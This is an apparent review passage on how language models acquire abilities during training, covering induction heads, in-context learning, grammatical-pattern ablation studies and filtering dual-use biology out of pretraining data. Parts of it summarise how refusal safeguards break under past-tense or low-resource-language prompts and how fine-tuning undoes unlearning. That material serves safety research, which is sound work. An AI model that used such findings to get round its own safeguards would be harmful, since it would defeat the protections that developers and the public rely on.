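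They propose that researchers learn to predict a model's properties before training ends, to correct its course during training, and eventually to design training that produces chosen properties. Developers can already predict a large model's final loss from smaller runs, but nobody can reliably predict its social bias. For example, if 40% of the training pictures of a profession show women, the finished image generator may not show women in 40% of its pictures of that profession.

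The case for such a theory is that without one, developers cannot foresee failures or know whether a fix will work on a larger model. Wen and colleagues' results support this concern, because ordinary test scores did not indicate the swings they found. Many engineers still see no need for a theory, because trial and error has produced one capable model after another and useful technology often comes before a full explanation. Biderman and colleagues give the example of the Wright brothers, who flew before anyone had a complete theory of flight, although they also made systematic measurements.

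Other researchers doubt that a theory of training is possible. A network has billions of weights that affect one another, chance influences every run, and models trained from different seeds give different answers to some questions even when their overall accuracy is the same. Biderman and colleagues answer that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with chance, and succeed by predicting averages. The frequency stages are a good example of this kind of regularity. They give less reason to expect it in the abilities people care most about, because those develop after word counts stop explaining most of a large model's behaviour.

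A newer proposal is to let AI systems do the research. They could run far more experiments than people can and find patterns too complicated for anyone to understand. If the resulting models were reliably better, human understanding might not be necessary. Biderman and colleagues reply that the research process would be as opaque as the models, and that people could not anticipate its failures. Their objection is weaker against an automated system that predicts failures accurately, because accurate prediction is one of their own goals.

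Researchers concerned with safety argue that millions of people already use these models, and that training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests can prevent harm now, while a theory may take many years. Biderman and colleagues accept that such safeguards are often necessary but add that they break easily, for instance when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense or in a language with little training text. These failures are a good reason to look for something better, but they don't show that changes to pretraining would be more resistant to the same attacks.

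Researchers can study only the checkpoints they can access, and the leading AI companies rarely release theirs. Most also keep the final weights of their strongest models private. Academic groups don't always share checkpoints either. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 study that trained ten models of the Llama 2 type, with 7 billion weights each, and never made the checkpoints public. Outsiders therefore depend on weaker models, some of which never develop the ability being studied. Every Pythia model that Rivière and colleagues tested on the stories about moved objects stayed at chance throughout training, so these checkpoints cannot show how a model learns to solve them.

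## Induction heads: when they form and what data they need

Even the smallest open models develop in-context learning early in training. This is the ability to use the text they are reading to predict what comes next, without any change to their weights. For example, given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model may continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. Much of the research on this ability concerns induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. Researchers disagree about how much of the in-context learning in large models comes from these heads.

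Part of the disagreement is about how to measure in-context learning. One measure is few-shot learning, the model's accuracy on a task after a few examples. The other is how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) used the second, subtracting the average loss on the 500th token of a text from the average loss on the 50th. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about e^0.4, or 1.5, times as much probability as the correct 50th.

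### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

After the sequence A B C A, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. For each token, an attention head computes two lists of numbers, a query that describes what to look for and a key that describes the information available at that token. The head attends most to earlier tokens whose keys match the current token's query.

The last A needs to find the token that followed the first A. In the first layer, however, the key for B contains no information about the token before it. The solution takes two heads in different layers:

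| Position | Token | Information the first head adds | Does it match the final A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "comes after A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "comes after B" | no |
| 4 | A | "comes after C" | (current token) |

The first head copies information about each token to the token after it. The second head, the induction head itself, attends to a token that comes after A, in this case B at position 2, and raises the score of B as the next token.

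This works for any A and B. A model can complete a character's surname that never occurred in its training data, which it could not do from n-gram counts. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found their model became worse at predicting this first "Mrs Potter" once it had induction heads.

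### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues tracked 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion weights. To find induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much each head attended to the token it should copy. Random sequences prevent a model from relying on familiar phrases.

The heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same period, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. The transition caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models, which cannot combine two heads in this way, had no such transition and never developed much in-context learning.

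Strangely, the final score was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one. Large models predicted better throughout the text but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. A score that compares the 50th token with the 500th therefore misses much of what large models do with context.

The timing alone could not show that induction heads caused the improvement. Other combinations of heads might have formed in the same period, and the larger models had only about 15 checkpoints each. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design so that one head could do the work of two. They replaced each token's key with a mixture:

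new key = s × key of this token + (1 − s) × key of the previous token

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. Because the key for B now contains some of the key for A, a single head can find the token that came after A. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is good evidence that the transition depends on access to the previous token. It is weaker evidence that the transition depends on induction heads in particular, since the new keys would help any other mechanism that needs the same information.

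### Which claims rested on lesions

The strongest evidence came from lesions. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. Disabling most other heads raised the score, probably because the damaged models predicted worse in general and had more to gain from repetition. Olsson and colleagues did no lesions on their full-scale models, and they graded their evidence accordingly:

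| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

Some heads in the 13-billion-weight model copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. During translation, one attended to the matching word in the other language. In text where each line followed one of several templates, another directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but they don't show how often this happens.

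Later lesion studies suggest that induction heads depend on other parts of the model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports disabling the strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and comparing the damage with that from 24 random heads. The experimenters concluded that induction circuits help cause in-context copying. But disabling the feed-forward part of the same layer did at least as much damage. In the smallest Pythia model they tested, this lowered the score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for disabling the head. A feed-forward block is much larger than one head, so this isn't a fair comparison. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the experimenters disabled a separate group of heads that track which context a token belongs to. The induction heads then attended to the right tokens less often, and the models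 predicted less accurately than when the same number of random heads were disabled.

### Stages in the shape of the loss

Olsson and colleagues already knew they were looking for induction heads. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find stages of training without deciding in advance which structures mattered. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how many ways the weights can change slightly without raising the loss much.

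A change to the weights counts as harmless here if it raises the loss by less than ε. As ε gets smaller, the volume of harmless changes shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the harmless range is from −√ε to √ε, so λ is 1/2, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the range 10 times smaller. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4 and the same change in ε makes the range only about three times smaller. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A low λ therefore means that the weights can change a lot without harm.

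To estimate the coefficient, Hoogland and colleagues took random steps around a checkpoint, much as Lee and colleagues did to estimate influence, and measured how far the loss rose on average. They did this throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million weights, and divided training wherever the coefficient briefly levelled off. This gave five stages:

1. The model learned which token tends to follow which.
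2. It learned common longer sequences and began to use the positions of tokens.
3. Heads that attend to the previous token formed.
4. Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved.
5. The model settled towards its final state.

The first two stages fit the n-gram results from larger models. The next two add to Olsson and colleagues' account by showing that the two parts of the mechanism appeared in order, with the part that depends on the other coming second. Training with other seeds produced similar stages. However, the theory, like the classical influence formula, strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates throughout training, but they treat the match between the coefficient and the stages as preliminary evidence. They did not alter the coefficient to see whether the stages changed.

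### Learning from context or storing in the weights

None of this explains why ordinary text leads a network to learn from context when it could memorise its training data instead. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied this question in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images, which let them control the data precisely.

The transformer receives eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a ninth image whose label it has to predict. The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each character keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can memorise it. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appears three times among the first eight, so the network can instead copy the label from the context. A second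 character also appears three times, so the network can't just choose the most common label.

Two tests separate the strategies. To test learning from context, Chan and colleagues used two new characters, four times each, and assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random. To test memory, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth character out of the context.

| Change to the training data | Learning from context | Storage in the weights |
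|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | better | worse |
| More characters, each one rarer | better | worse |
| More variation among drawings of a character | usually better | worse |
| Some characters much more common than others | worse | better for common characters |

Learning from context required both bursts and a large number of characters. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, just as a word can have several meanings. Recurrent networks with the same number of weights never learned from context on this data, so the network's design mattered too.

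In most of these experiments, the network gave up one strategy as it gained the other. The exception was training on data in which a character's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. All characters are equally common when α is 0, and the most common character appears ten times as often as the tenth when α is 1. With α at 1 and 12,800 characters (including rotated and mirrored versions), the top ten account for about 29% of the draws. At this level of skew, the network memorised the common characters but never the rare ones, and it still learned new characters from context. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly the same pattern, which may help explain why language models have both abilities. The best α could differ for other networks and training schedules.

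### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps. They made every sequence bursty, so copying from the context could always give the right answer. Even so, accuracy on the context test peaked and then fell, while the network slowly came to rely on its weights. The training loss kept falling, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

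Making the network deeper didn't prevent the decline. Data with more characters slowed it, even when Singh and colleagues kept the number of image–label pairs at 256,000 by using fewer drawings per character. Moderate skew (α = 1) delayed the peak and made the decline gentler, but at α = 2 the network never learned from context. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the network kept its in-context strategy when the final image exactly matched an image in the context.

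Singh and colleagues ran only two seeds per setting, although they found the same pattern with data built from a language model's token representations. More importantly, their network could eventually memorise every label it needed, whereas ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the in-context score never declined. The image experiments therefore show that in-context learning can disappear when memorisation is enough, but not that large language models are likely to lose it.

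### How often pairs have to repeat

Chan and colleagues measured what their networks did without looking for induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for the heads themselves in language models. They first asked when the heads form, and found that two training settings predict it well. If B is the number of sequences in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads begin to form after about

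574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, this means induction heads form after about 820 million tokens, or at step 390. When the batch size is doubled, the heads form after 55% more tokens but 23% fewer steps. Model size made no significant difference to when they formed in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Some of this agreement comes from converting steps to tokens, which multiplies both numbers by the same batch and sequence sizes. The formula still helps explain why researchers have reported induction heads forming anywhere from 64 million to several billion tokens into training. These counts partly reflect how the experimenters divided the data into batches and sequences, so they don't show how much text a model needs.

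Whether induction heads form depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on web text selected to vary how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. With fewer such passages, the heads developed more slowly and were weaker, and when only 30% of passages had a repeated pair, none formed.

They then trained 60 small models on artificial text with realistic word pairs, varying two properties, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of tokens that have appeared earlier in the passage. Reliability is how often the same token follows a repeated token each time. If "Mrs" appears twice and "Dursley" follows both times, the pair is reliable.

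| Frequency | Reliability needed for a fairly strong induction head |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 90% | 16% |

These thresholds come from a curve that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to their results. Reliability matters more than the number of repetitions. Induction heads formed at 10% frequency and 90% reliability but not at 90% frequency and 10% reliability, even though both texts contained the same number of repeated pairs. The comparison is well controlled because it changes how useful copying is without changing how often a pair repeats.

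In another experiment with fully artificial languages, skewed word frequencies mattered only near the threshold, where induction heads formed only if the language had both skewed frequencies and groups of words with similar uses. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' findings, since skew may have a large effect on whether a network memorises labels but little effect on whether it develops heads that copy pairs.

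### How much large models rely on induction heads

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports the lesion experiments that Olsson and colleagues lacked. It describes disabling the top 1% and 3% of induction heads in models with 8 and 20 billion weights, with random heads as a control. Few-shot accuracy fell, which seemed to support the 2022 claim.

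Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, suspected that such lesions had also removed function vector heads, which carry a summary of the task. To find these heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then inserted this average while the model read examples with shuffled answers and measured how far it restored the right answer.

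A comparison of induction heads and function vector heads covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But function vector heads usually had higher induction scores than 90% of all heads, and induction heads usually had higher function vector scores than 90% of all heads. A lesion aimed at one kind could therefore also affect the other.

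To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, then did the opposite. They used mean ablation and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling the function vector heads did much more damage, and the gap grew with model size.

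The results differed for the gap in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this gap more than removing function vector heads, although the difference shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. The conclusions of Olsson and colleagues and of Yin and Steinhardt are therefore partly about different abilities.

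Self-repair could hide some of the induction heads' importance, as in other lesion studies. Sparing the heads that act as both induction heads and function vector heads also means not testing those most like the translation head that Olsson and colleagues described. But how the heads are labelled cannot explain the whole result, because disabling function vector heads with low induction scores still did serious damage.

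The 2022 claim that induction heads do most of the in-context learning holds for small attention-only models, and there is good causal evidence that these heads help other models continue repeated text. For large models, the evidence for the claim was only correlational. Newer lesion experiments on models of up to 7 billion weights provide evidence against it for few-shot tasks, but the question remains open when in-context learning is measured by loss.

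Induction heads may still matter as a step towards function vector heads. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000, though these figures are rough because Yin and Steinhardt checked only eight checkpoints. Some heads turned from induction heads into function vector heads, and none changed in the other direction. Biderman and colleagues describe this shift as a model relying less on induction heads once it has memorised each task. Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest a different explanation, since function vector heads also take the task from the examples in the prompt.

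Researchers would have to block induction heads during training to find out whether they are a necessary step. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a suitable method for models with 1 and 2.8 billion weights. It excludes from the loss the tokens that a model could predict by copying.

Suppressing copying in a model that has already learned it doesn't seem to be enough to make it answer correctly. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports tests in which copying the ending of the most similar earlier passage gives the wrong answer. In a model with 360 million weights, the experimenters penalised attention to that ending in ten heads that favoured copying. The heads stopped attending to it, but the model never produced the right answer. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights on another billion tokens of natural text containing definitions made no difference either. When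 artificial practice examples made up 3% of the training text, the model stopped preferring the copied answer by the first checkpoint.

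## Removing a grammatical pattern from the training text

People accept sentences of kinds they have rarely or never heard. Most English speakers have probably never heard a sentence that begins "surprising though I know it may be that", yet they recognise it as correct. Like Gold's proof, this led many linguists to conclude that children have some inborn knowledge of grammar. The alternative is that a learner can work out a rare pattern from more common ones that resemble it. Examples of the pattern are direct evidence, and other sentences that help a learner infer it are indirect evidence. Nobody can raise a child who never hears a certain construction, but researchers can use data ablation to train a language model without it.

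### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald chose to remove an odd construction. "A" normally goes with a singular noun, but "a beautiful five days" has a plural one. The construction needs an adjective before the number, so "a five days" and "a five beautiful days" are both wrong.

Misra and Mahowald's corpus, BabyLM, has 100 million tokens in 11.5 million utterances. They labelled each word's part of speech and wrote a search rule for an article, adjective, numeral and plural noun in that order. To check the rule, they ran a much looser search, read through the results and revised the rule until it found 17 of the 18 genuine examples in their last sample. The one it missed had "pound" instead of "pounds". The final rule found 2,448 examples, about 0.02% of all utterances. After removing them, they repeated other sentences from the corpus to keep the number of training tokens the same.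 They trained three models with different seeds on each version of the corpus.

The test used 2,027 phrases that people had rated above 7 out of 10 and that never occur in the corpus. Each phrase has four faulty versions: one with the adjective and numeral swapped, and three that lack the article, the adjective or the numeral. Misra and Mahowald scored every version by

score = (log of the model's probability − log of the probability from word frequencies alone) / number of tokens

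Subtracting the second term prevents a phrase from scoring higher just because its words are common. The model passes an item only if the correct phrase scores higher than all four faulty ones, so chance accuracy is (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

| Model | Items correct |
|---|---|
| Trained on the full corpus | about 70% |
| Trained without the construction | 47% |
| Counts of two- or four-token sequences | 0% |
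| GPT-2 XL, for comparison | 78% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), for comparison | 83% |

Direct examples therefore added about 23 points, but models trained without them still did far better than chance. Familiar word combinations are unlikely to explain this, because the result for sequence counts was zero.

Misra and Mahowald also replaced the 2,448 examples with the same words in an order that English never uses, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37% on a matching test of the false pattern and about 43% on the real one, even though they had seen no examples of the real one. Something else in the corpus must therefore help models learn the real pattern.

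### Which other sentences taught it

To find that support, Misra and Mahowald removed other kinds of sentence along with the construction. They compared the average score these models gave the correct phrases with the average from models whose training text lacked only the construction.

| Also removed | Utterances | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | almost none |
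| Phrases like "a few plums" | 55,373 | large |
| These and sentences like "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large |
| Enough text to make numerals as common as adjectives after "a" or "an" | 571,874 | large |
| Random text, as many tokens as in the row above | 571,874 | small |

"A few plums" and "6 months is" both treat a plural amount as a single thing, as "a beautiful five days" does. When sentences like the first two were removed from the training text, the models gave the unseen "a beautiful five days" construction a 36.5% lower probability on average. Removing about nine times as much text at random did less harm, so losing text in general can't explain the drop.

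The fourth row is weaker evidence of grammatical generalisation. In the full corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do, which may be enough to make "a beautiful five" score higher than "a five beautiful". Balancing the two frequencies also affected a model that only counts four-token sequences, while the other removals had little effect on it.

Removing the related sentences had much less effect when the 2,448 examples stayed in the corpus. Misra and Mahowald also split the examples in half, one half with many different words in the construction and the other with the same few words repeated. Models usually learned more from the varied half, although varying only the numerals made no difference.

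### Fifteen patterns at once

A result from one construction might be a special case, so Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, made 15 filters that each remove a different grammatical pattern. They applied the filters to 83 million tokens of English Wikipedia and trained 160 models, half of them transformers and half recurrent networks, with five seeds for each corpus. They tested the models on the sentence pairs from BLiMP, as Chen and colleagues did with BERT.

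Some filters removed a whole structure. The filter described earlier removed sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" but kept phrases like "of lights" in objects. A model could still combine what it learned from those objects with the general rule that verbs agree with their subjects. Other filters removed a structure only for certain words. The passive filter, for example, removed passives of the verbs in the test but kept those of other verbs.

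The filters had little effect on the models' grammatical judgements overall. Transformers predicted ordinary text better than recurrent networks but were no better at handling the missing patterns. However, we can conclude little from the small effect for some of the patterns. Three filters removed only about 0.01% of the sentences, a few hundred in all. Similar transformers that Dai and colleagues trained on the full corpus got only 55% of the pairs right for one of those three patterns ("It's herself who Karen criticized") and 31% for another ("Should I ever join?"). Guessing gives 50%, so models trained on the full corpus had little knowledge of these two patterns for a filter to remove.

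Patil and colleagues showed that models can learn from indirect evidence, but not which sentences provide it. Dai and colleagues' influence estimates help identify those sentences. For one pattern, the test includes "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", and an influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". Both link "themselves" to a plural subject, but only the first has a relative clause inside the subject. For the 11 patterns where the comparison was possible, influential sentences met a filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test than random sentences did.

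Removing these sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern they supported by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 of them lowered accuracy less than removing 60,000 indirect ones. Many direct examples remained in the text, so this result doesn't show that they are useless.

Most of the largest drops in accuracy were on patterns that the models had barely learned, where the removal may just have changed which test wordings the models rated as more likely. An exception was the use of words like "ever" after "only". Models trained on the full corpus got 82% of those pairs right, but removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random ones did. Dai and colleagues also cite studies in which models generalised weakly from indirect evidence, or not at all.

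### Verbs that resist the passive

A learner also has to reject some forms that a general rule would allow. English speakers accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer" but not "One hour was lasted by the meeting", though they have probably heard neither. The exceptions vary by language (Kinyarwanda allows the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt"), so children must learn them, though adults are unlikely to explain them. Linguists call this problem Baker's paradox.

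In *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), Leong and Linzen tested two explanations of how learners know that some verbs, such as "last", resist the passive. The first, entrenchment, is that if a learner often hears a verb in the active and never in the passive, the absence is evidence against the passive. The second is that the passive suits verbs whose action affects something, and in "The meeting lasted an hour", the meeting does not affect the hour. In *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (2023), Leong and Linzen had looked for a correlation between a model's judgements and how often each verb is passive. But verbs whose action affects nothing are also rare in the passive, so a correlation cannot separate the two explanations.

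Leong and Linzen first checked that models make the same distinctions as people. Sixty participants, after exclusions, rated active and passive sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings fell by 61.9 points from active to passive for verbs of duration such as "last", and by 8.9 points for ordinary verbs such as "hit". Leong and Linzen then trained five models of the GPT-2 small design on 100 million words of web text. The drop in the models' scores for each verb correlated at 0.91 with the drop in people's ratings, compared with 0.68 for a model that only counts three-word sequences.

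Next they retrained the models on altered text. In one version, a verb that readily forms the passive appeared in the passive much less often. In another, a verb that resists the passive appeared with the subjects and objects of a verb that allows it. In a third, they added an invented verb, always in the active, and varied how often it occurred and with what kinds of words. The invented verb gives the best control, because the models could learn about it only from the added sentences.

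Frequency and meaning each affected the judgements, and neither changed the other's effect. Neither fully explained why some verbs allow the passive and others don't, so Leong and Linzen suspect that the text contains further evidence.

Dative sentences pose a similar problem. English allows "Lucy gave Divya a bag" and "Lucy gave a bag to Divya", but "donate" allows only the second form. Leong and Linzen cite a 2010 study by Perfors and colleagues, in which a statistical model learned from speech to children which verbs allow both forms. But that model has a built-in method of inference, so its success doesn't show that a transformer could do the same.

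### A rule learned and then lost

Frequency may also determine whether a model keeps a rule it has learned. Li and Sreedhar (*Natural Ungrokking*, 2026) trained transformers with 11.5 million weights and tested them on openings such as "Sue cried because". The girl's name calls for "she", but "he" is more common in the text overall. In one run on web text, the model preferred "she" in 94% of the test cases at step 925 and in almost none by step 3,500. It still preferred "he" after "Tom cried because". Two other runs also learned the rule and then lost it. The web text contained examples of the rule throughout, and the change was not visible in the loss curve.

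The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories in which "she" follows girls' names far more often than in the other corpus. The two corpora differ in many other ways, so Li and Sreedhar also altered TinyStories by changing "she" to "he" after girls' names. Changing every case destroyed the rule in all three seeds. Changing 43.7% of cases, which left about as many examples for the rule as against it, did not destroy the rule in any seed, but only one seed kept it fully.

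They repeated the experiment with the rule that "an" comes before a vowel sound. TinyStories has 485,862 examples that follow this rule and 20,731 that break it. If a share p of the correct examples changes to "a", the ratio of correct to incorrect examples becomes

(1 − p) × 485,862 / (20,731 + p × 485,862)

| Share changed | Correct examples per incorrect one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 96% |
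| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 66.7% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy on three unrelated kinds of grammar stayed within 5 points of normal. The edit is harsher than deletion because each change replaces a correct example with an incorrect one. Deleting half of the correct examples would still leave 11.7 for each incorrect one. Li and Sreedhar warn that filtering could keep a model from learning a rule just by making its examples rarer. They did not test this, and the models of Misra and Mahowald and of Patil and colleagues did reasonably well with no direct examples.

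Li and Sreedhar added sentences that follow the pronoun rule to the web text, up to three times as often as they appear in TinyStories, but no model recovered the rule. When they added all the examples before the point where models usually lose the rule, one of the three models followed it until the extra examples stopped. The added sentences used different names from the test, so the models may have learned the rule only for the names in those sentences.

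Li and Sreedhar recorded 42 predictions before seeing the relevant results. Of these, 22 were right and 12 were wrong. They could not score the other eight because a measurement or an edit had failed a check they had set in advance.

| Predictions about | Right | Wrong | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect of the amount of data alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Which rules survive in which corpus | 4 | 0 | 0 |
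| Public models (Pythia and OLMo) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| How frequent a rule must be to survive | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Changes inside the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying the pronoun rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Restoring it | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The timing of the added examples | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying the "an" rule | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |

They correctly predicted which corpus would preserve the pronoun rule and what would destroy it. One of their correct predictions about restoring the rule was that a very small number of added examples would not be enough. They wrongly predicted that enough added examples would restore it, and that the "an" rule would survive when the evidence on both sides was roughly equal.

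The effect may be limited to small models. In the Pythia models, the pronoun rule appeared early at every size tested, but the later collapse was deepest in the smallest model and did not occur in models with 410 million weights or more.

### Missed examples, small corpora and children

All the filtering studies depend on how well the filters work. If Misra and Mahowald's search rule missed one example in 18 throughout the corpus, about 140 remained in the "removed" condition. They therefore tested whether 300 stray examples could teach a pattern, using the false word orders in place of the real one, and found that the examples made almost no difference. This is good evidence but incomplete, because if "a few days" prepares a model for "a beautiful five days", 300 examples of the real construction might teach it more than 300 of a false one. Patil and colleagues made their filters remove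 too much rather than too little, which reduces the risk of missed examples but also discards some indirect evidence.

The small corpora are an advantage for studying how children learn language. Leong and Linzen cite estimates that English-speaking children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 26 to 91 million by the age of 13, so 100 million words is a realistic amount. However, Wikipedia and web pages differ from what children hear. It is also uncertain whether the results apply to large language models. Dai and colleagues point to evidence that training data affect small and large models in similar ways, but they could not check this by retraining large models. Their 270 small models alone took up most of the study's roughly 5,700 GPU hours.

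A model may make the same judgements as people but reach them differently. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) argues that a match in a single model proves at most that something is possible, and that comparing models that differ in a controlled way can explain more. The paper adds that researchers have to assume some link between a model's probabilities and human judgements, and that a different assumption can change the result.

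Filtered training provides the kind of comparison that Shah and colleagues recommend. Misra and Mahowald's results count against the claim that learning "a beautiful five days" requires either hearing it or inborn knowledge of grammar, but they don't show that children learn it from "a few days". Dai and colleagues suggest repeating their search for indirect evidence with speech addressed to children, which may support different generalisations than Wikipedia does.

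## Withholding a skill or a field of knowledge

Misra and Mahowald removed a construction from the training text, and their models still learned much of it from related sentences, which is useful for linguists to know. Some developers now filter dangerous material out of pretraining data, and a similar result there would mean that the filter had failed. Researchers can test such filters by data ablation, but they also have to ask how much data a model needs to catch up if it gets the material later.

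### Documents or tokens

Most safeguards are added after pretraining. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or they use unlearning, which is further training meant to erase particular knowledge. Neither reliably removes the knowledge from the weights. If the weights are public, anyone can download and fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo these safeguards. Filtering the knowledge out of the pretraining data should be harder to undo, because an attacker would have to teach the model something it never learned.

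The simplest filter drops whole documents. This throws away harmless text along with the target, and it misses short passages in documents about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, for example, but the model picked up basic French from passages quoted in a few of them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the chosen tokens stay in the model's input, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each chosen token in the input with a placeholder.

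### A model without dual-use biology

O'Brien and colleagues withheld dual-use biology, which serves medicine and research but could also help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, using the same design as one of the Pythia models. Their filter starts with a list of keywords. The full version sends documents containing at least two of them to a small language model, trained to recognise the subject, which selects the ones to drop. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

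For the main part of pretraining, the researchers preferred to filter too much rather than too little, so they dropped every document that the keywords caught, about 8.4% of the total. They used the second check in only one model, for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of dropped documents from 9.4% to 5.0%. They trained the filtered models twice on a little of the remaining text so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

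Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public multiple-choice test of the subject, where random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other language models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they showed the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it gave them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of other subjects, reading and common sense, so a general loss of quality doesn't explain the result. But the unfiltered model was also weak, because the researchers stopped training it once it could answer half of the original questions. They also warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

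O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effect of filtering lasted by fine-tuning the models on text about the withheld subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best earlier methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier methods but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The researchers doubt that this resistance is enough in absolute terms, since someone who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good training material, because experts have to prepare it.

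Filtering gave no protection when the prompt contained the information. The researchers had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions from summaries of research papers, with instructions to make them hard for a non-expert without the summary and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. A safeguard added after pretraining, which disrupts the model's internal processing of the subject, did help in this case. It worked best in combination with filtering, though no combination withstood every attack.

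### Medicine, token by token

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They tried to withhold it while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on educational web pages.

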